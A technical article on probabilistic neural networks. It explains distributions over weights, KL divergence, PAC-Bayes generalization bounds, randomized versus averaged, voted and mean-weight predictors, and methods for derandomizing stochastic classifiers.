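# Probabilistic neural networks: distributions over weights, randomized prediction and Monte Carlo averaging

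## From one setting of the weights to a distribution over them

Training a probabilistic neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, rather than a single value for each. To predict, one can draw new weights for every input, run the network once with the average weights, or average the outputs of many draws. The subject grew out of Bayesian statistics and the theory of generalization bounds (theorems that give an upper limit on a trained model's error on data outside its training set), and the two fields use some of the same words in different senses.

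### An ordinary network and its losses

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The matrix entries and the constants are the weights, which we collect into one vector w with p entries. Once the layout of the layers is chosen, w determines the function the network computes, so the network is often written as f_w or h_w. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains this notation for statisticians new to the field.

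A network that sorts inputs into k classes produces k scores in its last layer. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

A loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly h_w does on one example z, which consists of an input x and its correct label y. In the notation of Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, the training set S holds n examples z_1, …, z_n that come independently from one unknown distribution of data. Two averages matter:

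L̂_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, z_i), the training loss (or empirical loss);

L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], the population loss, where Z is a new example from the same distribution.

The hat marks a quantity that can be computed from the data. Users care about L(w), but it can't be computed because the distribution of the data is unknown. The two can differ greatly. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) starts from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones and still trained deep networks to nearly zero training error. Such a network does no better than chance on new data.

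The loss people usually want to minimize is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, cannot minimize it directly because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a predicted label, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Training therefore uses the cross-entropy, also known as log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

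Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues justify using cross-entropy in place of the error rate with the inequality 1 − p ≤ −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The left side is the chance of a mistake if the label is picked at random according to the softmax probabilities. Most classifiers instead output the most probable label, and the inequality then needs a correction. For example, if the correct label gets 0.49 and its only rival 0.51, the zero-one loss is 1 but the cross-entropy is only 0.713. Dividing the cross-entropy by log 2 makes it an upper bound on the zero-one loss, because a correct label that loses to another has a probability of at most one half. Dziugaite and Roy use this scaling for their two-class problem.

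### The weight distribution Q

We now replace the single vector w with a probability distribution Q over weight vectors. Each point in the space of weights is a network, and Q assigns a probability to each region of that space. A conventionally trained network is an extreme case, which Graves treats in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* as a "delta" distribution that puts probability 1 on one weight vector and 0 on all others.

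In practice Q is nearly always a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight i an independent normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, so training fits two numbers per weight. The speech-recognition network in Graves's experiments had 139,536 weights, so its mean-field Gaussian has 279,072 parameters. A Gaussian that allowed every pair of weights to be correlated would need a covariance matrix with about 9.7 billion distinct entries.

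Suppose that a network predicts well as long as w_1 + w_2 stays near 1. The good settings then form a long diagonal strip. A mean-field Gaussian makes the weights independent, so it cannot stretch along the diagonal. To stay within the strip, it has to keep both standard deviations small and cover only a short piece. The trained σ_i can then be much smaller than the range over which each weight could vary if the other changed to compensate.

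Drawing from Q is simple. For each weight, take a random number ε_i from the standard normal distribution and set

w_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i.

Each draw gives an ordinary network with one definite value for every weight. Suppose a classifier has two weights and predicts "yes" when the score w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 is positive. Let the weights have means 0.8 and −0.3 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2. For the input (1, 2), the mean weights give a score of 0.2, so the prediction is "yes". A draw with ε = (1, −1) gives the weights 0.9 and −0.5 and a score of −0.1, so the prediction is "no". Over many draws, about 31% of the predictions for this input are "no". For the input (2, 1), the score has mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.28, so practically every draw predicts "yes".

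Q represents infinitely many networks. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes its method as training an infinite ensemble, a group of networks that predict together, while only doubling the number of parameters. These networks can differ only in limited ways, because they all come from one distribution around a single mean. Averaging the empirical and population losses over draws from Q gives the expected empirical loss L̂_S(Q) and the expected population loss L(Q).

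### Measuring the distance between distributions

Training a probabilistic network involves a second distribution over the weights, the reference distribution Q0, and a penalty for moving Q away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities and average it over draws from Q:

KL(Q||Q0) = E_{w∼Q} [ log ( Q(w) / Q0(w) ) ].

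It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

Two coins show how it behaves. For a coin that lands heads with probability q and another that does so with probability p, the formula becomes

kl(q||p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where the lower-case letters mark the two-coin case. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 it gives 0.511. That number has a concrete reading. Five heads in ten flips are 165 times as probable with the fair coin as with the biased one, and the logarithm of 165 is 5.11, or ten times 0.511. So the KL divergence is the evidence per flip, on average, that the first coin is the one in use. Swap the coins and the value falls to 0.368, because the divergence is not symmetric. This is why the order of the arguments matters.

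The two-coin version applies directly to classifiers, because a classifier's errors are like flips of a coin that lands on "wrong" at the error rate. Generalization bounds for probabilistic networks compare the coin with bias L̂_S(Q) to the coin with bias L(Q). A gap of one percentage point gives a larger divergence near 0 than near 0.5. For example, kl(0.02||0.03) is 0.0019, nearly ten times kl(0.50||0.51), which is 0.0002, so small error rates can be estimated more precisely.

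For mean-field Gaussians the KL divergence is a sum with one term per weight. If the reference gives a weight the mean μ_0 and the standard deviation σ_0, and Q gives it μ and σ, the term is

log(σ_0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_0)²) / (2σ_0²) − 1/2.

Let the reference Q0 give each weight mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A weight that keeps this distribution under Q adds nothing to the KL divergence of Q from Q0. Moving its mean to 0.2 at the same spread adds 2.0 nats. Leaving the mean at 0 but narrowing the standard deviation σ to 0.001 adds 4.1 nats, and the divergence grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. An ordinary network, whose weights have no spread, is therefore infinitely far from any Gaussian reference. Q can stay close to Q0 only by giving many weights a wide spread, which keeps the loss low only if their exact values hardly affect it.

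### Two senses of "prior" and "posterior"

The usual names for Q0 and Q are "prior" and "posterior", and each has two senses.

In Bayesian inference, the prior P(w) expresses beliefs about the weights before seeing the data. The likelihood P(S|w) is the probability that the network h_w assigns to the labels in the training set. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product, so the posterior P(w|S) is proportional to P(S|w)P(w). The prior, the architecture and the data together determine exactly one Bayesian posterior. Blundell and colleagues point out that computing it is infeasible for a network of any practical size. They instead fit a Gaussian that comes as close to it as the Gaussian form allows. They call this the "variational posterior", and it may be a poor approximation.

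PAC-Bayes theory is the branch of learning theory that bounds L(Q); PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Its prior can be any reference distribution that does not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, and it need not represent anyone's beliefs. Its posterior can be any distribution chosen after seeing the data, and no likelihood has to connect it to the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues warn readers about this and add that it makes no sense to ask whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the true posterior, because there is no true posterior.

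The difference matters when someone fits the prior to data. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, let the mean and variance of their prior adapt during training and called the result "a funny kind of prior". This practice is debatable for a Bayesian, but in PAC-Bayes theory it breaks the guarantee unless the procedure accounts for it. To choose the width of their prior after seeing the data, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, fixed a list of possible widths in advance and accepted a slightly weaker bound that covers the whole list. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead split the data. By default, they train the mean of the prior on half of the training examples and evaluate the bound on the other half.

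### What else the name refers to

Probabilities turn up in most neural networks, and three of their uses are easy to confuse with a distribution over weights.

An ordinary classifier already outputs class probabilities, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives softmax with cross-entropy as the standard example. Those probabilities describe uncertainty about the label, while the weights are fixed. With a distribution Q over the weights, the predicted probabilities can also vary from one draw to the next. Suppose two networks drawn from Q give a label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, while two drawn from another distribution both give it 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but in the first the predictions conflict, and in the second both networks predict that the label is ambiguous. A single fixed network cannot show this difference.

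A network with fixed weights can also give random output. A language model, for example, usually samples its next word from its softmax probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A classifier can instead draw new weights for every input and output the most probable label under those weights. A system can do both, and then its answers vary for two reasons.

The third use shares only its name with the others. *Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Specht, 1990) describes a classifier that many textbooks and software packages still call by that title, but it has no distribution over weights. It stores each training example in a separate unit, which responds to a new input with a Gaussian bump that is highest when the input matches the example. Another unit for each class adds up that class's bumps, and the network picks the class with the largest total, after adjusting for how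 common each class is and how serious each mistake would be. The word "probabilistic" refers to these totals, which estimate how densely each class populates the input space. Setup is very fast because training only copies the examples, and the width of the bumps is the only number to tune. Specht reports that in one ship-identification task with 113 examples, 113 such networks ran in 9 seconds on a personal computer, while ordinary training was estimated to take over three weeks on a much larger machine. However, the time needed to classify one input grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

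Networks with a distribution over weights have other names too. Langford and Caruana, and later Dziugaite and Roy, called them "stochastic neural networks". "Bayesian neural network" is the common term when Q is a Bayesian posterior or an approximation to one.

### Origins

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight with a mean and a variance, and treated the KL divergence from the prior as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In 2001 Langford and Caruana added noise to the weights of small trained networks and obtained useful error bounds from as few as 100 examples. Graves showed in 2011 that sampling the weights could replace integrals that researchers had solved only for the simplest networks, which made the method usable with most architectures. In 2015 Blundell and colleagues removed the bias from Graves's gradient estimates and matched the accuracy of dropout, a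 standard technique that switches off random units during training. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy trained Q, the distribution over weights, by directly minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound. For networks with far more weights than training examples, they guaranteed error rates of at most 16 to 22% on a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

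## Predicting with a fresh draw, and the expected losses that measure it

The most literal way to predict with a weight distribution Q is to draw a new network from it for every input. Given the input (1, 2), the two-weight classifier from the previous section might draw the weights 0.83 and −0.54, compute a score of −0.25, answer "no" and discard the weights. For the next input, (2, 1), it draws a new pair, say 0.75 and −0.22, gets a score of 1.28 and answers "yes". If (1, 2) arrives again, the classifier draws a third pair and will probably answer "yes" this time.

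This rule is called the randomized predictor, the stochastic predictor or the Gibbs classifier. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues include the fresh draw in the definition and write Q for both the distribution and the predictor, so a loss can take a distribution as its argument. Each prediction uses one complete network, so it takes one forward pass and one random number per weight. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use this rule by default because PAC-Bayes bounds apply to its expected loss.

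### Averaging the loss over Q

The expected losses of Q are the losses of the individual networks, averaged with the probabilities that Q gives them:

L(Q) = E_{w∼Q}[L(w)] = ∫ L(w) Q(dw),

L̂_S(Q) = E_{w∼Q}[L̂_S(w)] = ∫ L̂_S(w) Q(dw).

If Q allows only a few weight settings w_1, …, w_k, with probabilities q_1, …, q_k, the first integral is the sum of q_j L(w_j) over j.

Each definition averages a network's loss over all the data, then averages over networks. The randomized predictor instead takes one input at a time and draws a network for it. A small case shows why the two agree. Suppose Q allows two weight settings and S contains four examples. The entries are zero-one losses.

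| Weight setting | Probability | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| w_2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average over Q | | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |

Averaging along the rows first gives 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Averaging down the columns first gives (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4, which is also 0.375. Both calculations add up the same eight numbers with the same weights. For a continuous Q and an unlimited supply of data, Tonelli's theorem allows the same exchange whenever the loss is never negative, which holds for the zero-one loss and for cross-entropy. The draw must also be independent of the input. Then

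L(Q) = E_Z[e(Z)], where e(z) = E_{w∼Q}[ℓ(w, z)].

With the zero-one loss, e(z) is the probability that the randomized predictor gets the example z wrong, and L(Q) is the probability that it gets an unseen example wrong. Like L(w), L(Q) cannot be computed. But L̂_S(Q) depends only on known quantities, though for a real network we have to estimate it by sampling.

### Fresh draws against one kept draw

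To avoid randomness at prediction time, one can draw w from Q once and use that network for every input. The expected error rate is still L(Q), but the likely gap between L(Q) and the error rate on an actual set of inputs changes.

Let N test inputs come independently from the data distribution. With fresh draws, each input has its own independent network, so the N outcomes are independent, and each is a mistake with probability L(Q). A single outcome has variance L(Q)(1 − L(Q)), and the observed error rate, being the average of N of them, has variance

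L(Q)(1 − L(Q))/N.

An ordinary network with error rate L(Q) has exactly the same variance. Nobody could tell the two apart by counting errors.

With a kept draw, the outcomes are independent only once w is given. The observed error rate then has mean L(w) and variance L(w)(1 − L(w))/N. The law of total variance adds the average of the conditional variance to the variance of the conditional mean, which gives

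E[L(w)(1 − L(w))]/N + Var(L(w)),

with both terms computed under Q. The two results are closely related, because L(Q)(1 − L(Q)) equals E[L(w)(1 − L(w))] + Var(L(w)). Fresh draws divide both parts by N. Keeping one draw leaves Var(L(w)) undivided, so no amount of test data makes it smaller.

Suppose that Q allows three weight settings, with error rates 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 and probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then L(Q) = 0.010 + 0.016 + 0.030 = 0.056. More than half of the expected error comes from a setting that Q picks one time in ten. The variance of L(w) is 0.0067, and E[L(w)(1 − L(w))] is 0.0462. Between the two extremes lies a common shortcut. Computers process inputs in batches, and it is faster to use one draw for a whole batch than one per input. With batches of size B, the variance is E[L(w)(1 − L(w))]/N + Var(L(w)) × B/N. On 10,000 inputs the example gives:

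| Scheme | Expected error rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| New draw for every input | 0.056 | 0.0023 |
| New draw for every batch of 250 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| One draw for all inputs | 0.056 | 0.082 |

Fresh draws would lead to about 560 mistakes, give or take 23, whereas a kept draw would lead to about 200, 400 or 3,000. If a supplier gave each of 1,000 clinics its own kept draw, about 100 clinics would have an error rate of 30% for as long as they used the product. With fresh draws, every clinic would have an error rate of 5.6%. One advantage of a kept draw is that the clinic can test it. On a hundred labeled cases, the bad setting would make about 30 mistakes and the others two to four.

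Experimenters often run through one test set several times with new draws, which reduces only part of the noise. If each of N test inputs gets R fresh draws, the variance of the overall error rate is

(Var(e(Z)) + E[e(Z)(1 − e(Z))]/R)/N.

More draws shrink the second term. The first term depends on which examples are in the test set, and only a larger test set reduces it. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used 100 fresh draws per test example in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*.

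Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, repeated the evaluation ten times with fresh draws and reported that the standard deviation across the ten results was around 0.001 or lower on all six of their datasets. One of these was Spambase, with about 920 e-mails held out for testing. A standard deviation of 0.001 there is about what would result if coin flips decided three or four of those e-mails and the rest were always classified the same way. So nearly all the networks drawn from Q agreed on nearly every e-mail. If one draw were kept for all N test e-mails, the standard deviation could be up to √N times as large, or 0.03 in this case, because errors that are independent under fresh draws can then occur together.

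### What L(Q) leaves open

We learn little from L(Q) about the particular network drawn. The only general limit comes from Markov's inequality, which implies that at most a fraction 1/t of the draws can have an error rate of t × L(Q) or more. In the three-setting example, the inequality allows at most 19% of the draws to have an error rate of 0.30 or more, and the true share is 10%.

Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds address this gap by bounding the error of the one network that the user draws and keeps. They hold with high probability over both the training sample and the draw. Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret introduced them in 2007. According to Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), nobody had used them in practice before their work on neural networks. The bound uses the training error of the drawn network, so a draw like the one with error rate 0.30 would get a high certificate.

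A guarantee for a single sampled model has several drawbacks. It adds a term to the bound, which Viallard and colleagues put at about 0.002 in one version, for 5,000 examples and 95% confidence. They also replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which is at least as large for the orders they use. The guarantee covers only the Q produced by a training procedure chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q at once. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes the resulting method, which is to learn Q, sample one model from it, deploy that model and give the guarantee for it.

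L(Q) also doesn't determine the error rate on any particular input. A value of 0.056 can arise because every network drawn from Q fails on the same 5.6% of inputs, or because the networks fail on each input in 5.6% of draws. A second query would correct none of the mistakes in the first case, but would probably correct any given mistake in the second, where every input can get a wrong prediction.

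L(Q) also does not determine the error of the averaged predictor, which averages the predicted probabilities over Q. Suppose there are two classes and every drawn network is fully confident, so that averaging is a majority vote. If 51% of the draws are wrong on a tenth of the inputs and none are wrong elsewhere, L(Q) is 0.051 but the vote is wrong on 10% of inputs. This is almost the worst case, since the error of a two-class vote is at most twice L(Q). If 49% of the draws are wrong on each input, L(Q) is 0.49 but the vote is never wrong.

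Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give an exact relation that covers any fixed classifier h. Let a be the average error rate of draws from Q on the inputs that h gets wrong, and b their average error rate on the inputs that h gets right. Then L(Q) = a L(h) + b(1 − L(h)), and hence

L(h) = (L(Q) − b)/(a − b), provided that a and b differ.

If L(Q) = 0.056 and b = 0.03, the error rate of h is 0.04 when a = 0.68 and 0.10 when a = 0.29. So guaranteeing the error rate of h requires information about a and b as well as a bound on L(Q). Leblanc and Germain used this relation to derive bounds for majority votes that were up to twice as tight as popular alternatives, though accuracy was sometimes lower.

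*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives the exact extra term for the mean-weight network, whose weight vector is the mean μ of Q. The term is [L(μ) − L(Q)] − [L̂_S(μ) − L̂_S(Q)], where L is the population loss and L̂_S is the training loss. We can compute the second difference from the training data, at least approximately. The first depends on new data, so it needs its own bound, and the paper's bound relies on the smoothness of the loss and the network.

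### The same input, two answers

The most practical objection to the randomized predictor is that it can give different predictions for the same input. Leblanc and Germain give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a diagnosis that changed between runs would erode trust and violate medical protocols.

With two classes, two queries on the same example give different answers with probability 2e(z)(1 − e(z)). Averaged over examples, this is at most 2L(Q)(1 − L(Q)), because the function e(1 − e) is concave. With L(Q) = 0.056, at most 10.6% of repeated queries give a different answer. The true rate is lower if the errors are concentrated on inputs that nearly every draw gets wrong.

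A low expected loss does not protect against someone who repeats queries on purpose. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, describe a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If each copy of a message independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a spammer who sends 300 copies gets at least one through with probability 95%. They add that randomized classifiers are hard to debug, test and visualize, and may give two people with the same features different outcomes. People use them anyway, partly because they have few alternatives. When Cotter and colleagues wrote, every algorithm they knew of with theoretical guarantees for training under statistical fairness constraints produced a randomized classifier.

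They asked how well a deterministic classifier can imitate a randomized one. Let f(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier predicts "yes" for x. The standard conversion is to predict "yes" whenever f(x) exceeds one half. This treats every input consistently, but it can badly distort the overall rates of "yes" and "no". If f(x) is 0.51 everywhere, the converted classifier always predicts "yes", while the original predicts "no" 49% of the time.

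Hashing preserves the rates better. A hash function turns the input's features into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, and the classifier answers "yes" if f(x) is at least that number. For a probabilistic network, one could compute the random number generator's seed from the input, so that each scan would always get the same weights but different scans would get different ones. Over many distinct inputs, the error rate would vary about as much as it does with fresh draws. Cotter and colleagues need only pairwise independence, meaning that the hash values of any two inputs behave like independent random numbers, because the variance of a sum depends only on pairs of its terms.

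A deterministic classifier cannot always closely imitate a randomized one when one input is very common. If 20% of all queries are identical and f is 0.7 for that input, any deterministic classifier must answer all of them the same way, so on some measure it will differ from the original by at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) converts randomized classifiers into deterministic ones with the same error guarantee for Gaussian and certain other continuous inputs, where no single point has any probability. For strings of d random bits, the proof requires d to be large enough; ten bits suffice when the error tolerance ε is 0.1 and the failure probability is 0.05.

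Although hashing is deterministic, it gives nearly identical inputs unrelated random numbers, so a spammer can still change the whitespace in a message and try again. Cotter and colleagues therefore group similar inputs into clusters. For a classifier that picks at random among a few fixed networks, they divide each cluster among the networks in proportion to the networks' probabilities. In the three-setting example, half of each cluster would go to the first network, 40% to the second and 10% to the third.

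They tested these methods on six datasets with randomized classifiers that chose among three to eight linear models. One task was to maximize the sum of the true positive rates at four chosen false positive rates, under a fairness constraint. On data about law students, the test score from the one-half threshold differed from the randomized classifier's by 0.099. Hashing differed by 0.001, and dividing clusters matched to three decimals. Thresholding did poorly on three of the six datasets. These were small models under many constraints, which favors randomization. Thresholding can cause much less error in a network whose draws nearly always agree.

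Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) reply in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, which considers fairness between similar people. They call a classifier metric-fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α d(x, x′) + β, where d measures how different two people are and smaller α and β mean a fairer classifier. They prove that hashing can be almost as unfair as possible, even if the original classifier was perfectly fair. When f is close to one half for a group of very similar people, hashing gives any two of them opposite answers about half the time.

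Their simplest remedy is to draw one threshold r at random, keep it for everyone, and answer "yes" when f(x) ≥ r. This preserves the original fairness exactly, but its drawback resembles that of a kept network. If f is 0.5 for everyone, the threshold approves either all applicants or none, so the variance of the approval rate is 0.25 however many people apply. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give nearby inputs the same value. It raises α by at most one half and β by a small amount, and stays close to the original rates.

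Others defend randomness itself. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomized classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones on some performance measures. For example, if a lender must approve exactly 30% of applicants and half of them have identical good records, only a lottery meets the quota without inventing a distinction between them. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result. For the plain error rate on a fixed population, randomization has no advantage over the best single network, because L(Q) is an average and at least one w in the support of Q must do as well. However, nobody knows which w that is.

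Randomization can also help when people change their features to get a better result. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that under certain conditions the best randomized classifier is then more accurate than the best deterministic one. That randomized classifier is chosen to account for how people will change their features. A Q trained to fit data and stay near a prior doesn't account for this, so it could still have the spam filter's weakness.

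## Four ways to turn the distribution into a prediction

A spammer who resends one message many times gains nothing from a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. Three common rules turn Q into such a filter. The mean-weight predictor runs one ordinary network, whose weights are the mean μ of Q. The averaged predictor averages the class probabilities of all the networks in Q,

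p_Q(y|x) = E_{w∼Q}[p(y|x, w)],

and outputs the label with the highest average. The majority vote takes only the top label from each network and outputs the label that the largest share of Q favors.

Averaging and voting can disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and three equally likely networks assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 to the correct label. The vote picks the wrong label by two to one, but the average probability of the correct label is 0.62, so averaging picks the correct one. For a neural network and a continuous Q, neither rule has a closed form, so in practice both are approximated with a finite number of draws from Q. The theorems below apply to the exact versions.

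### Averaging and the log loss

Take one example with correct label y, and let p_w be the probability that network w gives to y. The averaged predictor gives y the probability E[p_w], so its log loss is −log E[p_w]. The randomized predictor has the expected log loss E[−log p_w]. Since −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

−log E[p_w] ≤ E[−log p_w].

This holds for every example, so it also holds on average over any dataset or the whole population. Therefore, for any Q, the averaged predictor's log loss is never higher than L(Q).

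The expected log loss equals the averaged predictor's loss only when all the networks give y the same probability. The gap between them is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of p_w to its geometric mean. For two equally likely networks with p_w = 0.9 and 0.1, the expected log loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204, and the averaged predictor's loss is 0.693. The second derivative of −log p is 1/p², which is at least 1 because p ≤ 1, so the gap is always at least half the variance of p_w. In the example, this lower bound is 0.08 and the true gap is 0.51. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves a slightly sharper bound and builds on it a training objective that favors a Q whose networks differ.

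The comparison is with a typical draw, so the best draw can still have a lower loss than the average. In the example, the network with p_w = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, which is much lower than the average's. L(Q) is linear in Q, so putting all of Q on the best single network always minimizes it. Masegosa concludes that minimizing the expected log loss leads to the best Q for averaging only when no average beats the best single network.

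Jensen's inequality does not carry over to the error rate. Suppose there are two labels, and 90% of the networks in Q give the correct one a probability of 0.51, while the other 10% give it 0. A network drawn at random from Q is wrong 10% of the time. The average probability is 0.459, so the averaged predictor is always wrong on this input.

### Voting and the error rate

The majority vote has a guarantee for the error rate. Let e(z) again be the probability that a network drawn from Q gets the example z wrong. If the vote gets z wrong, the correct label cannot have more than half of Q behind it, because a label with more than half always wins. So e(z) is at least 1/2, and 2e(z) is at least 1. If the vote is right, its loss is 0, which is no more than 2e(z). In both cases the vote's loss is at most 2e(z), and averaging over examples gives

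L(vote) ≤ 2L(Q).

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove the two-class version example by example in this way, and extend it to networks that output a number instead of a label. For these networks, the averaged predictor errs at most twice as often as a predictor that draws a network from Q and then draws the label from that network's probabilities. In the example with 0.51 and 0, this doubly random predictor errs 54% of the time, so the bound is 108%, which is true of any predictor.

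The vote can do much better than a random draw or somewhat worse, even when L(Q) is the same. Consider three equally likely networks with an average error rate of 1/3. If each is wrong on a different third of the inputs, two of the three are right on every input, so the vote is always right. If instead two networks are wrong on the same half of the inputs and the third is always right, the average error rate is still (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3, but the two outvote the third on that half and the vote is wrong there.

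This ratio of 1.5 is the highest possible with three equal voters, because at least two of them must be wrong for the vote to fail. With many voters the ratio can come close to the factor of two, as in the previous section's example, where 51% of the draws fail on the same inputs.

Such cases are rare in practice, and *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a condition that excludes them. With two classes, every example splits the networks into a majority and a minority. Q is "competent" if, for every t up to one half, wrong minorities with a share of at least t are at least as common as right minorities with a share of at least t. Compared with the randomized predictor, the vote's error is lower by the share of the wrong minority where the vote is right, and higher by the share of the right minority where it is wrong. Competence makes the average decrease at least as large as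 the average increase, so L(vote) ≤ L(Q). The pair of networks that fail together violates the condition, because a right minority of one third occurs on half of the inputs and a wrong minority never occurs.

### How often two draws fail together

L(Q) is the same in both three-network cases because it ignores whether the networks make the same mistakes. A second number captures that. Draw two networks independently from Q and let T be the probability that both get a new example wrong. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, call this the expected tandem loss. Given z, both draws fail with probability e(z)², so T is the average of e(z)². Whenever the vote fails, e(z) ≥ 1/2 and 4e(z)² ≥ 1, which gives

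L(vote) ≤ 4T.

With two classes, T equals L(Q) − D/2, where D is the probability that two draws disagree. D doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabeled data can help estimate it. The formula also shows that 4T is a tighter bound than 2L(Q) exactly when D exceeds L(Q).

A sharper bound uses the mean and the variance of e(z) together. The mean is L(Q) and the variance is T − L(Q)². The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, and applying it to the event e(z) ≥ 1/2 gives, for L(Q) < 1/2,

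L(vote) ≤ (T − L(Q)²) / (T − L(Q) + 1/4).

Researchers call this the C-bound. For two classes, the three bounds compare as follows in the three-network cases.

| | Errors on different thirds | Two networks wrong on the same half |
|---|---|---|
| L(Q) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Both draws wrong, T | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Draws disagree, D | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Bound 2L(Q) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Bound 4T | 0.444 | 0.889 |
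| C-bound | 0 | 0.800 |
| True error of the vote | 0 | 0.500 |

The order of the bounds differs between the columns. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* gives the general rule. If D is at least L(Q), the C-bound is the tightest and 2L(Q) is the loosest. Otherwise, 2L(Q) is the tightest.

These bounds contain population quantities that must be estimated from data. The C-bound has small differences in its denominator, and *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) calls estimating and optimizing it in that form impractical. T is easier to estimate, but it involves two draws, so the KL divergence from the prior enters its PAC-Bayes bound twice. This hardly matters for the random forests in the experiments of Masegosa and colleagues, because a vote among 100 trees with a uniform prior has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6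 nats. In those experiments, adjusting the voting weights to minimize the bound on 4T typically did not increase the test error, while minimizing the bound on 2L(Q) concentrated the weight on a few good trees and usually made the forest worse.

For a probabilistic network the KL divergence runs to thousands of nats, so counting it twice in the bound on T loosens that bound considerably. In one MNIST run of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the KL divergence divided by the number of examples is 0.138 and the expected training error is 0.095. On the training data T is at least the square of that error, 0.009. Even if T were that small, the PAC-Bayes bound on it would be about 0.27, and the resulting bound on the vote's error, four times as large, would exceed 1. Doubling the certificate for the randomized predictor gives a bound of 0.63, which is at least below 1. The vote's test error was 0.057.

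### The mean of good weights can be a bad network

Averaging weights is different from averaging predictions, and no general inequality guarantees that the mean-weight network predicts well. For example, the network f(x) = v·tanh(ux) has one hidden unit and two weights, and it predicts the sign of f(x). At (u, v) = (1, 1) it computes tanh(x). At (−1, −1) it computes −tanh(−x), which is the same function because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). If the correct label is the sign of x, both networks are always correct, and so are the randomized predictor, the averaged predictor and the vote. But the mean of the two settings is (0, 0), where f is zero for every input, so the mean-weight network can only guess the label.

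Larger networks have many more such copies. Flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged. Swapping two units together with their weights also leaves it unchanged, so a hidden layer of n units has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings. An exact Bayesian posterior with a prior that is symmetric around zero gives every sign-flipped copy the same probability, so the posterior's mean network is useless. A mean-field Gaussian has a single peak, which training can place around one of the copies, and the mean is then a sensible network.

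For a two-class linear classifier with a Gaussian Q, the mean-weight predictor and the vote make the same predictions. The score of a random draw is normally distributed around the score of the mean network, so more than half of the draws share its sign. The factor of two for the vote therefore also applies to the mean-weight predictor. With hidden layers, the scores are generally not symmetric around the mean network's score, so the two predictors can differ.

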